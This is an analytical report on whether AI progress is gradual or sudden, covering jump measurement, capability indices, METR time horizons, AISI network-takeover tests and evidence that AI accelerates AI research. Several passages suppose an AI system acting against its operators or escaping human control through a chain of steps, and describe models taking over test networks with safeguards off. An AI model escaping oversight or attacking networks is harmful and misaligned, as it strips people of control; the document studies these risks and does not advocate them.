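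This concession is unusually clear, but the event it describes would be a poor warning sign, because strong AGI is already close to what a precursor should warn of. The word "deploy" is also a problem, because a company could build such a system and use it only for its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that people might not be able to tell whether somebody had built AGI, even afterward. Both groups wanted better indicators and said they were working on them. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

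The agreement about timing didn't last. In the statement, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Thomas Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033. The revised forecasts of November 2026 show that Lifland's group now expects events to happen much sooner and thinks AI is already speeding up progress. The statement didn't define a "dramatic" acceleration, so both camps can still claim that this speedup fits their view.

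### How fast AI has spread

The main opposing reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes six of the essay's claims, starting with the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress.

People who argue that AI adoption is rapid usually cite the number of users. Generative AI reached 40 percent of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. ChatGPT had 100 million users after about two months. Surveys show that most American doctors use AI.

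Narayanan and Kapoor reply that these figures count people who have tried AI and are a poor measure of how much they use it. A computer cost far more than a chatbot, so its early buyers probably used it more. ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users chose one on a given day. Many of the doctors used AI to transcribe their notes, and the share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

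Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a count of users is a poor measure of economic change. But their figures come from 2024 and 2025, when most people used AI by chatting with it, and may not apply well to agents that can carry out a whole task. They also concede that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster. If better products keep making AI easier to use, the effect may turn out to be larger.

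### Research as the exception

A harder objection to the diffusion view is that most of its speed limits hardly apply inside an AI company. In this respect, AI research looks more like AlphaZero learning chess than Waymo developing self-driving cars. The company is its own customer, needs no regulator's approval to let an agent edit its training code, and injures nobody when an experiment fails.

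Narayanan argues that faster research wouldn't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory. He treats recursive self-improvement, human-like AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as four separate achievements, none of which guarantees another. He compares them to the islands of Hawaii, which sailors can call by one name from a distance but need to tell apart as they get closer. He expects automated research to do best on goals that a computer can check, such as making models faster and cheaper. Limits on computing power and real-world data might also slow it.

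This answer is more convincing about the economy than about danger. In a May essay in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. They were discussing human attackers, and they think society can prepare by strengthening its defences. But an AI system that acted against its operators wouldn't have to wait either. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms is therefore little evidence against the sudden-jump view.

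### Their answers to the events of 2026

The May essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. After looking at growth and unemployment, Thompson had agreed that AI's economic effects so far resembled those of a normal technology, but he thought its risks did not. The same month, Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long and that Google hadn't checked whether the agents had copied existing code. They still accepted the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

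In August 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan reported an experiment in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave leading AI agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to spend on each. The people who wrote the original papers judged the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of one budget for running AI models unspent. When an automated reviewer found problems, the agents mostly added caveats.

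Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that AI had written them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that their well-known position might have influenced the study, so they had recruited collaborators who disagreed with them. A commenter noted that some of the failures, such as poor budgeting, might come from the software that directed the agents rather than from the models, which would make them easier to fix. The experiment supports the claim that judgment was still a bottleneck in mid-2026, but not the claim that it will remain one for long.

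Narayanan and Kapoor have also made some concessions. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling it achievable in the laboratory and asking what would follow if a company managed it within a year. He said his framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity such as self-improvement made AI's future effects very different from its past ones. He still expected those effects to take decades.

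In November they founded a research organisation to study the bottlenecks between AI's abilities and its effects on society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, list the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects the world needs evidence on. They still argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's abilities will, but now say that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change".

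## Do AI capabilities advance in jumps?

Yudkowsky expects a single AI system to leap far ahead of everything before it, while Christiano expects somebody to build a slightly worse version first. The history of technology offers some evidence on how often such leaps happen, and AI now has enough history for researchers to look for them there too.

### Measuring a jump

To measure a jump, researchers fit a line or curve to the earlier results and work out how long the new result would have taken at the old pace. They then subtract the time it really took. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example. Suppose a technology scores 600 and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. The jump is

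(800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years

Whether an advance counts as a jump depends heavily on the curve it is measured against. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Measured against an exponential curve, it arrived about 400 years early. But the largest British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for ships in general, had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a form of singular growth. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The same curve implied infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

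### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas, including bridge spans, explosives and chess programs. The researchers mostly chose areas where they suspected a jump, so their counts are more like an upper limit than an average. They recorded every advance that was at least ten years ahead of the earlier trend, then judged whether it was a clear break from that trend or might be noise.

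A study of 38 historical trends found 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, 39 of them worth at least a century. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump. Most of the jumps were doubtful because the earlier data were sparse or erratic. Only ten events in the study clearly broke with the trend by more than a century.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, suggests causes for several of the ten jumps. One common cause is a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane was about as fast as an ocean liner, but it couldn't fly across an ocean. Planes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none had the range to cross without stopping. The first that did, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles are a similar case, because an unpowered missile has to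 travel at thousands of miles an hour to reach another continent. Grace points out that anyone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump.

Nuclear weapons combined a threshold with new physics and a huge increase in spending. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT to twice its power, per unit of weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, though it isn't clear that they were cheaper explosives. Other jumps happened because somebody was willing to pay for one unusual feature. In the First World War, Germany built a gun that fired shells 25 miles into the air, mainly to frighten Parisians. It was inaccurate and its barrel wore out quickly.

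These cases fit a broader pattern in which measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while all other measures averaged 0.7. General ability in AI is more like overall performance than a single feature, which is a reason to expect fewer jumps in it. The two AI trends in the study were also smooth. Chess programs were never more than a few years ahead of their trend. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, was also only a few years ahead, so even a famous breakthrough may not be a large jump.

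Grace also found that fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and that in fourteen of them, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, someone who sees a jump should also expect faster progress afterward.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single test can't track AI for long. At first nearly every model fails it, and a few years later nearly every model passes. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) therefore combines many tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. It uses a statistical method called item response theory, which *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an independent explainer, describes as a way of placing models and benchmarks on the same scale of difficulty. In its usual form, the expected score is

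1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise as ability increases. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. A computer then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Models don't have to take the same tests, so an old model and a new one can be compared through the models in between. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

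An index point has no meaning outside the index, so going from 150 to 160 may matter much more to the world than going from 140 to 150, or much less. The best models' scores are also uncertain by about three points either way, or two or three months of progress at the recent pace. And a single score hides differences between fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee gives OpenAI's model 166 points overall, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering.

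### How the time horizon works

METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group calculates it. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt each task six times. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to t, the time the task takes a person:

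chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50 percent time horizon, the value of t at which that chance is one half. AI is usually several times faster than people on tasks it can do, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. The chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

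The horizon depends on the kind of work. METR (2026) found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer through its screen, as a person would, partly because models process images poorly. The tasks tested also have clear instructions and answers that a program can check, unlike much office work.

The bigger problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66. Joel Becker of METR told him that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. When METR expanded its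 tests in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest (METR, 2026).

### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept only the 17 models that set a new record and tried 5,000 dates at which the trend might bend. The best fit was a bend in April 2024, when growth rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The speedup could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the bend could have come as early as March 2023. Epoch AI didn't test whether smooth exponential growth would fit equally well.

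Other measures mostly give the same result. Epoch AI found that time horizons began to grow about 40 percent faster in October 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January update, they were growing about tenfold a year by then, compared with threefold before 2024. Epoch AI later found the acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was a coding test in which a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools, so it may not measure what recent training has improved.

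The acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, also called "thinking" models. In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and the older kind, and found growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. There was also an initial jump. The best model in the summer of 2024 had 130.0 points, and that September OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6. At 6 points a year, this gain would have taken about 13 months. It took just under three, so the jump was equal to around ten months of progress at the older rate, or anywhere from three to thirteen months given the uncertainty in o1-mini's score. This combination of a modest jump and a doubled growth rate is much as Grace's observation would suggest.

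Since then, progress has stayed close to a straight line. The line Epoch AI drew in September gives 165.3 points for the start of that month and 168.0 for mid-November, plus or minus several points. GPT-6 Astra, which came out in that period, scored 166. Two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, led the index in November.

The time horizon is less informative about late 2026. In Globaia's November summary, METR's trend still ended with a model from April at roughly 17 hours, just past the point where the measurements become unreliable. The public index is also limited, because it covers only models that people outside the companies can test, whereas METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled relies partly on unreleased models.

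### A worked example: Claude Mythos Preview

The last model in METR's trend is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. At the time, it looked like the start of a much faster trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an article on a forecasting blog, analyses Anthropic's published scores. These come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

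Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out on 5 February with about 153 points. Mythos Preview had about 161. The earlier pace was 15.5 points a year, so the gain of 8 points would normally have taken

8 / 15.5 × 12 = 6.2 months

It took two months, which makes the jump about four months.

Anthropic also estimated how much the trend had sped up, and the estimate depends on where the trend is assumed to bend. If it bends at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. If it bends one model earlier, at Opus 4.5 in November 2025, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. In both cases, the line rises about 11 points between the bend and Mythos Preview. The cases differ mainly in whether that rise took two months or more than four.

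| Method | Time taken | Time needed at the old pace | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores read off the graph | 2.0 months | 6.2 months | 4.2 months |
| Trend bends at Opus 4.6 | 2.0 months | 8.6 months | 6.6 months |
| Trend bends at Opus 4.5 | 4.4 months | 8.2 months | 3.8 months |

The size of the jump is therefore fairly stable, at four to seven months, but the new pace is almost unknown, so extrapolations differ widely. Under the article's two speedups, time horizons would double every 1.6 months or every 0.7 months. The article estimates a horizon of 87 hours for Mythos Preview. After seven more months, that would grow to slightly less than one working year at the slower rate and more than forty working years at the faster rate. METR's figure for Mythos Preview was far below 87 hours, but its tests couldn't have measured a horizon that long.

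If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the jump would have been about three months instead of four. The company might also have worked harder on the abilities that its internal benchmarks measure, which would inflate the score. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human researchers and said it didn't know whether the faster pace would continue.

The next models suggest that progress did not continue at four times the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos Preview and was back on Anthropic's old trend. That is weak evidence, since Opus 4.7 was already nearly finished when Mythos Preview appeared. The public index is more informative. It rose by 5.5 points between early February and late April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and then by less than one point over the next four months. A burst like the one in spring, or a pause, can look like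 a new trend to anyone who measures while it is happening. For example, GPT-4 held the top score for almost a year after March 2023, and then progress sped up.

All these jumps are tiny by AI Impacts' standard of ten years' progress at the earlier pace. But that standard is hard to apply to AI, because ten years' progress would be 155 index points, and the best models of 2026 are less than 50 points above GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT.

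### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers had argued earlier about whether AI advances in jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, collected tasks, such as arithmetic, that small models failed almost completely and larger ones suddenly began to do. The paper defined an ability as emergent if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

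Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has n parts, a model gets each part right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if everything is right. The chance of a correct answer is then pⁿ, which stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply:

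| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting 10 steps right | Chance of getting 50 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% |

When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored the same answers with partial credit, much of the abruptness disappeared. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. Wei and colleagues had considered scoring as an explanation but thought it incomplete, because some jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer's group answered that those tests are also scored all-or-nothing, and that a score based on the probability the model gives to the right answer rises more smoothly.

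This is a good reason not to infer a sudden change inside a model from a sudden change in its scores. But partial credit isn't always the right measure of what a model can do in the world. A proof fails if it has one false step that nobody can repair, and a burglar may have to open every lock to steal anything. For such tasks, the score that changes abruptly may be the one that matters. The formula exaggerates somewhat, because it assumes that a model can't notice and fix its own mistakes.

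### Mathematics in 2026

In 2026, AI began to solve famous open problems in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. Results from those months included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI in November.

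By AI Impacts' method, this is a jump of more than 33 years, because more solutions came in half a year than in 34 years at the old pace. Over roughly the same period, the best ECI score rose by a few points, about as the trend predicted. General ability therefore rose smoothly while results changed very abruptly.

Part of the difference arises because the index averages mathematics with other fields, and the best models are stronger in mathematics. More of it comes from the shape of the scoring curve. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath in early 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June, scored 88 percent. The two models are about 12 points apart on the ECI. If a benchmark's curve is steep enough, a 12-point gain can take a model from failing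 nearly all the problems to solving nearly all of them.

Open problems are also all-or-nothing, and many were just beyond what people could do. Some of the rush of solutions may also come from effort, if AI companies have set large numbers of agents to work on problems that would bring them publicity. The pace could then drop once the more approachable problems are solved, though there would still have been a jump in what AI had achieved.

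### The UK's test networks

Hacking is a more worrying example. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can take them over. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July, had never done so.

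GPT-5.6 Sol scores 162 on the ECI and GPT-6 Astra scores 166, a difference of about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace. Yet Sol failed every attempt at the institute's test, while Astra always succeeded. An attack on a network is a long chain of steps, so the table above suggests how this could happen without a leap in the underlying skill. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup mistake gave the models more access than intended.

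Signs of an abrupt change have also appeared outside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) counted about 1,500 serious software flaws disclosed in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Many of these could be a backlog, since the first good tool for finding flaws can search decades of old code at once. Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack.

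### What this means for the sudden-jump view

By late 2026, no released model had jumped far ahead of the trend in general ability. Reasoning models are the most instructive case because they resemble Yudkowsky's missing ingredient. Developers added a new way of training to systems that already had most of the necessary parts. This produced a jump equal to perhaps ten months of progress, and a faster pace afterward. The effect was large, but far smaller than in his scenario. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who expects the decisive leap to happen once, without smaller ones beforehand. It does make such leaps look unusual, as does AI Impacts' finding that a given trend has a clear jump equal to a hundred years of progress about once in a thousand years.

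The hacking results, however, undermine part of Christiano's argument, his expectation that a slightly worse AI will have nearly as much effect as a better one. On the institute's hardest network, a model that was a few months behind had no success. If escaping from human control also requires a long chain of steps, and a failure at any step would expose the attempt, a similarly small improvement could turn a harmless model into a dangerous one. This would be the abrupt change in behaviour that Yudkowsky predicts, even though the index had stayed on its trend.

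AI can cross a threshold in one field without crossing those in others. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. A sudden change in the whole world would require AI to cross many thresholds at nearly the same time, or a single threshold that was enough to cause the change by itself.

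People can also see a threshold coming if they test for easier versions of the same ability. AI beat the small network in April, months before it beat the hardest one, just as rocket speeds pointed to the intercontinental missile before it existed. This method requires tasks slightly beyond what current models can do, and METR's experience suggests that such tasks will be hard to supply. Timothy Lee calculates that timing one programmer on a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, if METR could find someone willing to spend a month on it.

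## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Evidence from inside AI companies can already test part of the research-first view. By May 2026, AI was writing most of Anthropic's code, but that doesn't show how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, because a company can automate nearly all its coding and still make progress at close to its old pace.

### Four measures

The published figures mostly belong to one of four measures, which people often confuse:

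- the share of a company's new code that AI writes
- the share of tasks that AI completes without help
- labour uplift, or how much faster researchers would have to work without AI to match their output with it
- the speedup of overall progress, or how much faster the company's models improve than they used to

Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI does 80 percent of that work without taking up any of their time. By Amdahl's law, they can get only about 1.7 times as much work done. Overall progress speeds up by less, because they still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments. Part of the progress comes from training models with more computing power, which faster coding doesn't provide.

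Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, explains labour uplift in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, April 2026). A company has a fourfold uplift if it would be just as happy to lose all its AI tools and have employees who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and meetings.

### What the companies have published

*When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives Anthropic's most detailed figures. In May 2026, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Human review of the extra code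 had also become a bottleneck.

On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, Claude's success rate reached 76 percent in May, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Engineers choose which tasks to give Claude, so the rate can also change because they choose different tasks.

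To test research judgment, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and had various Claude models suggest a next step. A Claude model that was shown how each session ended then compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of the time.

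On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that its research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, pointed out that this figure measures running time, not results. An agent that spends all night on a failed experiment raises it as much as one that makes a discovery. OpenAI itself expected overall progress to speed up less than its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

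Later in September, Anthropic estimated the overall speedup at 1.5 times or more, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The estimate appeared in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical and safety report released with the model.

OpenAI's second report titled *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November, estimates that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. Success rates varied widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A researcher who mostly monitors training runs would gain much more than one who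 writes inference code.

### How far to trust self-reports

In a March 2026 Anthropic poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic found this estimate plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives a figure of only two times, from a February survey.

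A randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 gives good reason for caution. Experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer when the developers used AI, according to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) adds that the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

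The 19 percent slowdown is weak evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, because the tools have improved enormously since the trial and part of the slowdown came from developers' inexperience with them. The gap between the developers' perceived and actual speed is more relevant, because Anthropic's poll relies on the same kind of judgment. People may notice how quickly the code appears and forget the time they spend checking it.

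METR has found it hard to repeat the trial. In February 2026, it reported that its follow-up had selection problems, meaning the people and tasks were no longer representative (METR, 2026). As AI becomes more useful, developers become less willing to work without it. If they withhold the tasks on which it helps most, the experiment will underestimate the speedup. METR considered paying participants more for shorter, more intensive experiments.

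In another February study, METR (2026) tried a cheaper method, using 5,305 records of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from seven of its own technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time the staff actually spent. AI reduced the time by a factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. These factors apply only to tasks on which people chose to use AI, and someone who saves nine-tenths of the time on a tenth of their work becomes only about 10 percent more productive overall.

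In May, METR (2026) published a wider survey with separate questions about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. People do some tasks because AI makes them easy, so speed can rise much more than value. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a factor of 2.5 for March 2027. METR questioned whether the gains were this large, partly because its own staff gave lower estimates.

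The same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the company's use of an employee survey. It said the sample was too small, the questions weren't detailed enough, and their framing could have affected the answers. METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence about the overall level of risk.

### Working out uplift from the amount of code

In July, Kwa tried to estimate labour uplift without asking anyone how productive they felt. He started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code as before. A simple economic model treats research output as a combination of code and everything else, such as reading, planning experiments and interpreting results. If code output grows by a factor M, other work stays the same, and researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, the uplift is

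U = M^β

Kwa assumed that coding had taken half of researchers' time, so the uplift was the square root of 8, or about 2.8. That share is a rough guess, and the uplift would be 1.9 if it were 30 percent and 4.3 if it were 70 percent.

The estimated uplift is much less sensitive to how well extra code can replace other work. If code replaces other work poorly, researchers would have little use for more of it, and would write eight times as much only if coding had become about 23 times as fast, in one version of the model. They would then spend just 17 percent of their time coding and have more time for everything else, for an uplift of 2.75. If code replaces other work well, coding would need to be only about four times as fast, and researchers would spend nearly all their time on it, for an uplift of 3.1.

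The value of the extra code is harder to determine. In the 2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, but that comparison included only ten developers, so the figure is very uncertain. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase would be about 4.4-fold after adjusting for this. The uplift would then be about 2 in a version of the model where AI helps less with the most important code. Researchers may also write programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, or write more code because coding has become fun. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5, but he noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

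Greenblatt estimated in April that the uplift was only about 1.55. He thought a true fourfold uplift very unlikely, and wrote that he would expect much faster AI development if he came to believe it. The difference in dates explains little of his disagreement with Kwa, because Anthropic's code output per person was already 5.8 times its old level in the first quarter. By Kwa's formula, that implies an uplift of 2.4. Correcting for longer code would reduce this to about 1.8, much closer to Greenblatt's figure.

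To get from labour uplift to faster research, Greenblatt suggested that the pace of software progress might be proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

If computing power stays the same, Kwa's uplift of 2.8 makes software research only about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic said in April that AI was well short of doubling its progress, while Kwa thought the company's researchers were more than twice as productive.

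### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for released and unreleased models and data on training compute, staffing and AI use. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying it had "unprecedented access to internal data".

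METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment shared this view, though some disagreed. The staff considered the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3-fold or 3-fold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary of the assessment, reports that METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup was 1.4.

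METR was confident that the company hadn't sped up by increasing its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably contributed more in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, then AI alone multiplies the pace by

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

which matches the factor of 1.7 that Lifland's group uses in its forecasts.

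METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. But Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that this might change soon.

METR's companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), compares these findings with what Anthropic had told the public in August. The public report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a less definite private version, in which the central estimate was just under two and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher than two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration.

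### Doubts about the doubling

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could not publish important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, or details about bottlenecks and forecasts. It did say that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

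The redactions matter most for the 80 percent figure because outsiders can't check METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, though they can argue about benchmark scores. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities work. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free AI use for the assessment. One of METR's staff had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

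The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included is also hard to interpret. METR considered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration isn't real. Or its competitors may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, which would make a comparison within one company more reliable. Anthropic may also have sped up more than its competitors.

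The shape of the trend is also open to argument. Unreleased models' scores kept rising faster than the old trend. This makes it much harder to defend explaining the scores as one jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate, although the public models' scores alone would fit that explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) found that the data fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. On this reading, growth still accelerated, but part of the year's gain came from a single large step that may not recur.

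Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program or another model can grade. Training may have improved performance on such tasks more than the ability to manage a long, messy project. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers this limitation important but the central finding still significant. Better tests may not settle the matter soon. METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warned that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

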